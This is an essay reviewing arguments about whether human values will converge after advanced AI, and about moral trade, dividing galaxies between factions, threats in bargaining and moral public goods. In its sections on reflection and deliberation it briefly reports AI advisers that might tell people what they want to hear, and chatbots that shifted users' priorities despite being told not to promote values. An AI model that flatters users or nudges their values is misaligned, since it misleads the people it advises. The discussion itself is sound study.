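Convergence would also make it matter less who is in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, report that a surprising number of people expect a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the world. This belief could weaken the motive for a power grab, because an idealist gains little by ruling if her rivals would eventually make the same choices. But it could also weaken resistance to a power grab, because other people would have less to fear from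 her eventual values.

A near-best future would require a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and then act on it. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether this would happen. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might do that instead, or she might keep helping the poor because she had cared about them all along. Better arguments about what is best can bring people together only if they are willing to change what they do in response.

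### The case for convergence

Many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI could help resolve both kinds of disagreement. It might also be much better at philosophy than we are. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they can barely do philosophy at all. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points.

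Values have also moved in a common direction. According to the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they industrialise and then shift to knowledge-based work. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate, a participant called OscarD added that factory farming survives partly because ending it would be costly. Once almost nobody eats animals, OscarD argued, people will no longer need to excuse the practice and will probably come to see it as terrible. OscarD also suggested that very rational people might treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence, since their equally rational peers have different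 ones. They might then defer to an annual survey of everyone's views, and so act alike even though their intuitions still differed.

Deference of this kind works only if people agree on who their peers are. A believer who thinks unbelievers cannot recognize the most important evidence has no reason to defer to a survey in which most respondents are unbelievers.

### Short walks and long ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of today's agreement is about means, not ends. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a hedonist thinks only pleasant experience makes a life go well, while someone else thinks a life goes well when you get what you want. Both can support building hospitals. But with advanced technology, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the other would consider a poor life. People can likewise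 agree on all of MacAskill's societal primary goods and still want to use them for incompatible ends.

Pressure from outsiders also produces agreement. In 1890, after the United States government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups that no longer needed to trade with their neighbours or fear them would have less reason to conform.

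Another reason for doubt is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could move much further apart as they reflect more. If two people each walk 10 metres from the same spot, they must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

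People's views may also wander as they reflect, instead of keeping to one direction. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, each person's view takes a random walk, so the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. This conclusion changes if something pulls the views back, as a strong argument might. The table assumes that two people start with the same view, and that each person's view moves one unit in a random direction along a line every year. With a pull, each view also moves 1% of the way towards some other view every year.

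| Years of reflection | Typical gap with no pull | Both pulled towards the same view | Pulled towards two views 50 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 9 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 10 | 51 |

(The typical gap is the square root of the average squared distance.)

Even a weak pull towards the same view keeps the two people close together indefinitely. The comparison with walkers therefore shows that agreement today is poor evidence of agreement later, but not that reflection will drive people apart. That depends on whether anything pulls everyone towards the same view.

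### Why did values become more liberal?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for caution about treating the spread of liberal values as evidence that reflection brings rival values together. We learned our values from the societies this history produced, so we would probably regard it as progress wherever it had led. Modern values might also have been much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

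The trend may also have economic causes. If liberal values spread because liberal societies grew richer, the trend could stop once human labour loses its economic value. Countries may also have become more alike because being alike made trade easier and war less likely.

None of these explanations rules out a role for argument. Pressure from Britain led many countries to abolish slavery, for example, but people in Britain had to turn against slavery first, and a defender of convergence can reasonably say that moral argument helped to persuade them.

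Progress has also depended on who could demand it. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do this. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. People may also be able to design digital minds that never complain about servitude, whether or not it is bad for them.

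In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay, OscarD replied that a minority who sincerely look for moral truth could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse agreed that this would work if better views were more persuasive on average, but he worried that bad views might spread more easily.

Tremlett raised a related worry based on the history of religion. A faith that lets its followers worship other gods may lose ground to one that forbids this and seeks converts. If moral views compete in the same way, the world could converge on an intolerant one, which would probably not lead to a near-best future.

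### If there are moral truths

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers might discover the same moral truths. But those truths could be very different from what people already want, and may seem weird or even alien to most people.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make demands on them, as they sometimes avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept those truths and ignore them, just as many people already believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

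Both points can be disputed. People often accept laws that require them to do what they would not do alone. Someone who would never give a third of her income to strangers may vote for a tax that takes as much, because her neighbours must pay it too. A society that agreed on the moral truth could likewise enforce it by law, though enough people would have to care about the truth to pass the laws.

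The moral truth may also be less alien than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. If goodness is a property of certain experiences, and anyone who has such an experience tends to recognise that it is good, then people's own experiences would draw them towards the truth. Even selfish people might end up wanting much the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but advise against being confident in it. They add that humans might be unable to have the best experiences, just as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

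Realism therefore gives some reason to expect shared beliefs, but less reason to expect people to act on them.

### If there are none

Anti-realists deny that any such truths exist. On one common version of this view, the right outcome for each person is the one she would prefer after ideal reflection. She would then have little trouble caring about it, but other people would have little reason to end up preferring the same outcome.

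MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that ethics has too many "free parameters", meaning details that only a person's own preferences can settle. Two people who want to maximise happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Others would also disagree about whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and how much. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give first intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far a person is willing to move from her present values.

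Tyler John, a grantmaker and researcher who took part in the symposium, said that an anti-realist could expect convergence only if people cared about reasoning well, nearly all reasoned in the same way, and could reach definite conclusions by reasoning that way. He rejected all three assumptions. His off-the-cuff estimate of the chance that people in general would converge on what is right was about 2.4 in a million.

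Such a low figure depends on how exact the agreement has to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a near-best future, which they think is a very small target. Probably the best reply to the anti-realist half of the dilemma is that people can live in peace with far less agreement. They don't need to share a theory of happiness, so long as nobody thinks the remaining differences are worth fighting over.

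Michael St Jules, another participant, does not believe in objective moral truths but still expects people to agree that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing if the sacrifice is small enough. This agreement alone would rule out some of the worst futures. But St Jules expects people to keep disagreeing about which beings are conscious, whether species and ethnic groups matter in their own right, and how to compare populations of different sizes. Another participant added religion and nationalism as further sources of dispute.

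People have fought over several of these things before. Someone who thinks her neighbour's digital servants are conscious slaves will probably not tolerate the practice. Partial convergence would therefore reduce the number of disputes, but some of those that remained could still give an idealist a reason to take control.

Many people take a position between the two halves of the dilemma, expecting humans to converge with each other because of their shared nature, but not with AI systems or aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than it looks, because human nature seems too vague to settle so many details. They think that if reflection does lead people to such precise agreement, the cause is probably something outside human nature, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. Those arguments should also persuade other intelligent beings. Their objection is weaker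 if people need to agree only enough to keep the peace, since shared human needs might produce that much agreement.

### Who judges the arguments?

Reflection can settle a dispute only if people can tell which arguments are better. Wei Dai's first objection to the Forethought essay was that people disagree about this. For example, one philosopher may reject a moral theory because it implies that something monstrous is right in a single case. Another may accept that implication because the theory is simple and explains everything else. More intelligence could help each of them build a stronger case without bringing them closer to agreement.

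Wei Dai thinks that solving this would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, and that the solution would have to convince everyone. This requirement may be too strict, since scientists have learned a great deal without first agreeing on a complete theory of scientific method. But an engineer can show that a method works by building an aeroplane that flies, and moral philosophers have no comparable test.

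AI does not remove the problem. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse said that a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers. People often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so an AI might learn something that resembles it but is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

Many users might prefer AI advisers that don't challenge their views. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Even an honest AI adviser might struggle to explain a conclusion that took the equivalent of a million years to reach. They compare this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important.

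Wei Dai's second objection is that the vast majority of people lack the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. This seems less serious than the disagreement about arguments, because people can learn and AI could help them. But Wei Dai expects AI to make matters worse or help too little. If the experts disagree about what good reflection is, it also isn't clear what an AI tutor should teach.

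The third objection, which Wei Dai raises, is that morality is in large part a competition for status. People seldom admit this, because saying that you hold a view to impress others lowers your status. Even if Wei Dai is right, the competition could either bring views together or keep them apart. People who want approval tend to copy those around them, which makes their views more alike. But a group can also gain status by seeming purer or more enlightened than its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep the disagreement alive. Neither better arguments nor abundance would remove that reason, because one group can rise in rank only if another falls.

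### What happens when people deliberate?

Experiments can test a small part of this. One of the best-known systems for doing so is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues. It reads group members' opinions on a political question, drafts a statement for the whole group, and revises it after they criticise it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine did better than human mediators at finding common ground, and that groups were less divided afterwards. Its first statements represented majority and minority opinions in proportion, but its revised statements gave minorities extra weight.

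A newer experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: work requirements for Medicaid, an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by the police.

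Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them neutral questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers then measured how much the discussion narrowed the gap between each group's most extreme opinions, on a seven-point scale.

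| Preparation | Groups | Change in opinion gap during discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from an AI | 128 | −0.56 |
| Written reflection alone | 132 | −0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 131 | −0.37 |

Talking to each other brought people closer whether or not they had reflected first, and the AI seems to have helped a little more. The AI model that asked the questions also scored the discussions on qualities such as justification and respect. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median group that had watched the video. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members initially disagreed.

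Other results give less reason to expect convergence. Before the discussion, people who had reflected alone held slightly more extreme opinions than those who had watched the video. This fits the theory that people reasoning alone mostly find support for what they already think. By the end, participants in all three conditions had changed their minds by about the same amount, so the AI seems to have led people to reconsider sooner without increasing how much they changed their minds overall.

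These experiments measured agreement on particular policies, and the sessions in Li and colleagues' study lasted about half an hour. Even citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue together, usually meet for days rather than years. People can agree on a policy for different reasons, and nobody in these studies had to decide what ultimately makes a future good. The results are some reason to hope that people can discuss such questions better, but they are very weak evidence about where a society would end up after decades of reflection.

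Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values themselves. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or promote any values.

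All three chatbots still shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text. The effect had almost vanished by the next task. The researchers found no sign that people's values had become more alike, although a study of this size could have missed a small change.

A ten-minute conversation is unlikely to change anyone's ultimate values. But if most people spent years reflecting with the help of a few similar AI systems, small pushes in the same direction could add up. People might then agree because the systems shared a bias, and they might be unable to distinguish this from agreement on the truth.

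## If values stay apart, can the parties trade, or is the conflict only postponed?

People resolve a conflict over values if they come to want the same thing. They compromise if they still want different things but accept an arrangement that suits both sides. If they defer the conflict, they will later have to resolve it, compromise or fight. Reflection may never resolve the deepest disagreements, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade and compromise are the most likely route to a very good future.

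### Moral trade

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each thinks makes the world better. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. Each is frustrated that the other won't make a small sacrifice for a good cause. Neither changes the other's mind, but they make a deal: Paul gives up meat, and Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

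Even people with opposing goals can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can still work if they disagree to some extent about how effective each side's campaigners are. If each believes their own side's are twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the two donations together do as much good as $500 given to their own side alone. Both should still agree to the swap if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

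Ord thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle to such trades. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Escrow could discourage cheating, because each friend would deposit money and lose it by breaking the deal. But no contract can establish whether Paul would have given up meat without it.

### Dividing the galaxies

*Convergence and Compromise* applies the same idea to space. Suppose most people want a good version of ordinary life, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other galaxy that ships can reach. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, far more than ordinary life needs, and the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wants,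 even if the utilitarians were a very small minority.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, cite similar ideas from 1990s science fiction and Nick Bostrom's 2014 proposal to keep the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth and turn almost everything else within reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. In their own version, people preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and rearrange the rest of the cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They acknowledge that both sides lose something, since Earth's life could not spread and the optimisers could not touch Earth.

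The online essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes a more gradual division. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and protecting sacred places, from exotic ones, such as maximising total welfare. Mundane values mostly concern people and places near Earth, and moderate resources satisfy them. Exotic values can use any amount of resources, however far away. The cosmos would therefore be divided into layers by distance from Earth. On Earth, people would still go to work and to parties, but extreme poverty and factory farming would be gone. Further out, people would live for centuries, and further still they would have mechanical bodies or live in simulations. The outermost layers might contain nothing we would recognise as a person.

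The essay uses a small calculation to show why both sides would accept. Suppose the mundane side gets 100 points from having all the nearby resources and 1 point from having all the distant ones, and the exotic side gets the reverse. If each side starts with half of everything, each has 50.5 points. If the mundane side then trades its distant resources for the exotic side's nearby ones, each has 100. Both gain only because they want different things, so swapping would achieve nothing if both valued nearby and distant resources equally.

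The author gives such an outcome a chance of only about 5%, the product of four rough estimates:

| Condition | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| The two still want different resources when the division happens | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

It makes sense that the last figure is the lowest, because a swap needs secure property and reliable promises, which are harder to enforce over galactic distances. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts iron-clad. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, is less sure that anyone could enforce a deal so far away. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light years across, so a message from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a parliament at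 the centre. A faction that broke its word could also destroy the inspectors before they reported it.

For this reason, Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide space is before the first ships leave. The factions could each take a region, or every ship could carry the same agreed mixture of their values, so that no faction would gain by grabbing extra territory. Either plan works only if the AI systems on board keep their original goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard.

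A bargain that both sides accept may also be unfair. Tomasik expects each side's share to reflect its chance of winning a fight, so those without power get only what somebody else will pay for. They could sometimes get a lot this way. For example, if most people care little about digital minds and treating them well is cheap, a concerned minority could pay everyone else to do it.

### When both sides want the same stars

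Trade helps much less when the parties have linear preferences and want the same resources. Suppose one group wants to fill every galaxy with bliss, another wants to fill them all with wisdom, and each controls half of them. Neither group gains by swapping galaxies. Both might gain by creating beings that are very blissful and very wise, an example of what *Convergence and Compromise* calls a hybrid good. But even if these beings were nearly perfect by both standards, each group would only double the value it could have produced in its own half.

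Groups with similar values may have the least to trade. Two religions can agree that worship is the most important activity in the universe, but if they worship different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both. Either religion might gain more by trading with environmentalists.

Few people today have linear preferences about the cosmos, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if altruists with the right values were one in 1,000 people, they would be about one in 100 of those with linear preferences. If everyone in that group were equally wealthy, these altruists would control only 1% of the group's wealth and could not expect to gain much by trading with the other 99%.

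### When one side's paradise is the other's atrocity

Dividing the cosmos also assumes that each side can ignore what the other does with its share. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias horrify others. One person may see nature as full of suffering, while another sees living in an environment run entirely by AI as a kind of torture. In response, its author argued that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That helps only if nobody spreads wild nature to those galaxies. The author had no good answer for someone who could not tolerate any suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare.

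Suppose each side values its own half of the cosmos at 50 points and the other side's half at −60. An equal division gives each side a total of −10, so both would prefer an empty cosmos. They could do better by bargaining over what happens inside each half. If each side gave up the practices the other hated most, each might value its own half at 40 and the other half at −10, for a total of 30.

Tomasik gives an example of such a bargain. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists would destroy most of them to end the suffering they contain. If each side has an even chance of taking control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. Instead, they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with insects that the larger animals don't need, and to keep some of every species. This deal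 is possible because the ecologists care more about big, majestic animals than about termites. If each side values it at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

*Stratified Utopia* also suggests blocking information that comes from the outer layers, so that people nearer Earth can still find meaning in ordinary life. This might spare their feelings, but someone who objects to torture wants it to stop, whether or not she hears about it. People also can't meaningfully consent to a division if they don't know it exists.

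People whose aims cover the entire cosmos are the hardest to satisfy. Baum and Owe discuss the view that natural processes are valuable even on lifeless planets, so people should leave all of space roughly as it is. They are sceptical, because Earth seems far more valuable than a dead planet. Someone who holds the view, however, would lose almost everything if others rearranged every galaxy but one. Baum and Owe also consider the opposite view, that people should replace even Earth with something better if they can, and admit they cannot definitively refute it. Its supporters would lose very little by sparing Earth.

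### Things that people cannot divide or will not sell

*Stratified Utopia* concedes that contested holy places do not fit the scheme. Some people would mourn if the Jewish temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

Ord suggests ways to handle choices that people cannot split. He imagines two people who would achieve more by working together, although each would rather work alone than join the other's project. If the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns. If it comes only once, they can toss a coin, or one can compensate the other by redirecting charitable donations. Two faiths could take turns praying at a site, but they could not take turns having a permanent building on it.

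Compensation can also backfire. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up something sacred makes them less willing to compromise, but that they are more open to exchanging one sacred thing for another. A government might therefore be more likely to reach a deal with a rival by recognising its claim to a different shrine than by offering it cash.

### Threats

Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob would be glad to have met Alice if they had traded, but after a threat he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her, whether or not he gives in. *Convergence and Compromise* treats such threats as one of the main dangers to a future based on bargaining.

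Offers and threats can be hard to tell apart. Ord observes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. He argues that this would not make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if the offers did more harm than good. His argument is less reassuring in Alice's case, because she can make her threat whether or not Bob has offered her anything.

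If Alice carries out her threat, a small share of resources can do enormous damage. Suppose people devote 1% of all resources to things Bob abhors, and he thinks each unit of these is as bad as 100 units of good things are good. Even if the other 99% goes to good things, the bad outweighs the good by 100 to 99, so he would prefer an empty universe. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to those who do.

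MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. They are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### How the outlook depends on what is valuable

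How much trade can achieve for humanity depends on which moral view is correct. On some views value is bounded above, meaning there is a limit to how good the future can be, and a modest share of the cosmos may be enough to get close to it. On unbounded views, more resources can always make the future better.

Views also differ in how they combine good and bad things. Some add the two together before applying the ceiling, so a vast surplus of good can outweigh some atrocities. Others total good and bad separately, so once the good reaches its ceiling, it cannot make up for any more of the bad. The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusions for a future in which people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

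| If the correct view of value is | and bad things weigh | a future with most of the possible value is |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, good and bad added together | Not very heavily | Likely |
| Bounded above, good and bad added together | Heavily | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, good and bad totalled separately | Either way | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative |
| Unbounded above | Not heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely if rival views are also linear |
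| Unbounded above | Heavily | Unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, only the linear views would fall well short. Since nobody knows which view is correct, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving at least a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. This would take very little from the others and might achieve almost everything the easily satisfied views value.

MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of what it could. Partly because of the prospects for trade, he now puts the figure at 5–10%. This estimate sets aside the risk of futures with astronomical suffering, which threats might cause.

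### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Mia Taylor and MacAskill, describes a kind of trade that works well even when everyone has linear preferences. A moral public good, such as reducing poverty in distant countries, is something many people value for moral reasons but each would underfund if acting alone.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulated copies of herself, which only she values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. A galaxy of copies is worth 1 point to her and a galaxy of civilisations is worth a thousandth of a point, so if she acts alone, she makes copies. But if all million owners agree to build civilisations, she gets a thousandth of a point from each galaxy, or 1,000 points. If there were only 500 owners, she would get half a point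 from the agreement, which is less than the 1 point she gets from making copies, so she would have no reason to join.

The paper then adds ordinary comforts, which give less extra satisfaction as people get more of them. This time the world has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and each person values a dollar spent on her own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

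| Who decides | Spent on comforts | Spent on copies | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A sole ruler has nobody to make the agreement with, so Forethought recommends distributing power widely. But people must also be able to coordinate, because each would prefer to keep making copies while everyone else contributed to the shared good.

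Voluntary contracts do not easily solve the free-rider problem. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person may hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. With advanced technology, someone could even alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the shared good. Nobody would then ask her to pay for it, and it would still exist, as she had originally wanted, but only if enough other people had not done the same.

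For now, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. This is a sensible answer to free-riding, but a government strong enough to tax whole galaxies could also ban things that only a minority values. They compare this danger to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that a hedonist might consider among the best things money can buy.

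The results also depend on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income, however much good each dollar would do. If they continue, making shared goods cheaper will not persuade them to give more. Spreading wealth can even reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and people want one unit each for themselves before they care about anything else. A single ruler who cared at all about the shared good would spend 999 units on it, while 100 people would together spend only 900. The ruler spends more only because she wants so little for herself.

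The shared good may also be one that only part of humanity values. A nationalist who cares 100 times more about her country than about the world would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Two large countries could each fund a national project very efficiently, and their rivalry would continue on a larger scale.

### Compromise now or decide later

Drexler's paretotopia is a compromise in which people can keep their different values because everyone gets far more than they have today, but they would still dispute what anyone should be allowed to create. In viatopia, people defer the largest choices in the hope that they will later agree or find a trade. The long reflection also defers these choices, with more emphasis on agreement. Dividing the galaxies would be a one-time compromise meant to last, whereas Drexler expects continuing cooperation.

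A compromise can also postpone a conflict. *Stratified Utopia* considers dividing the cosmos by time, with mundane values in charge for the first million years and exotic values afterwards. When the million years ended, people on Earth would have to hand over their home. The paper favors dividing the cosmos by place, which sets no such deadline.

Whether to settle now or wait depends on what the parties can learn and how their relative power changes. Suppose A and B are equally strong and can settle now for 50 points each. If they wait, they have a 40% chance of discovering that their aims are compatible, and each would then get 90. Otherwise, they will divide 100 points according to their strength at the time. They also go without some benefits while they wait.

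| What the parties do | A can expect | B can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 50 | 50 |
| Wait at a cost of 5 points each, still equally strong | 61 | 61 |
| Wait at a cost of 20 points each, still equally strong | 46 | 46 |
| Wait at a cost of 5 points each, while A grows strong enough to take 80 | 79 | 43 |

Both sides gain by waiting if learning takes few resources and their relative power stays the same. B can also accept some loss of strength, because it might benefit from what the parties learn. But if B expects to get less than about 32 points when their aims turn out to be incompatible, it does better by settling now. If A refuses, B is in much the same position as Fearon's declining state and may prefer to fight.

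Tomasik expects concern about wild-animal suffering to spread, so he would not accept a small concession now. He compares this to a startup that turns down a buyer in the hope of a better price, and admits that holding out can go wrong. Groupon refused Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Waiting may also make people harder to satisfy. Someone who wants a comfortable house and a long life might give up her claim to distant galaxies in exchange for them. Once she is very rich, her remaining wants may be linear in resources, and she may compete for the galaxies too. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that the same bargaining procedure can therefore give very different results at different times. An early bargain is easier to reach, but she might trade away something whose value she does not yet understand.

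The parties could avoid some of this difficulty by settling different matters at different times. It would help to agree early not to make threats and to guarantee everyone enough for a good life, because almost any later settlement will need both. They can decide who permanently owns distant galaxies later, provided nobody takes them in the meantime. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that waiting may be a mistake if humans are quickly losing influence over the future, since they may have little left by the time they have finished learning.

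Keeping ownership open is difficult even when everybody agrees to it. Suppose governments let a company mine an asteroid for twenty years without owning it. By the end, the company may have built refineries there, thousands of people may depend on them for work, and any government that tries to remove the company will seem to be taking its property. Ord's idea of escrow could help: before mining, the company would deposit money that it would lose if it refused to leave. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the company than the asteroid.
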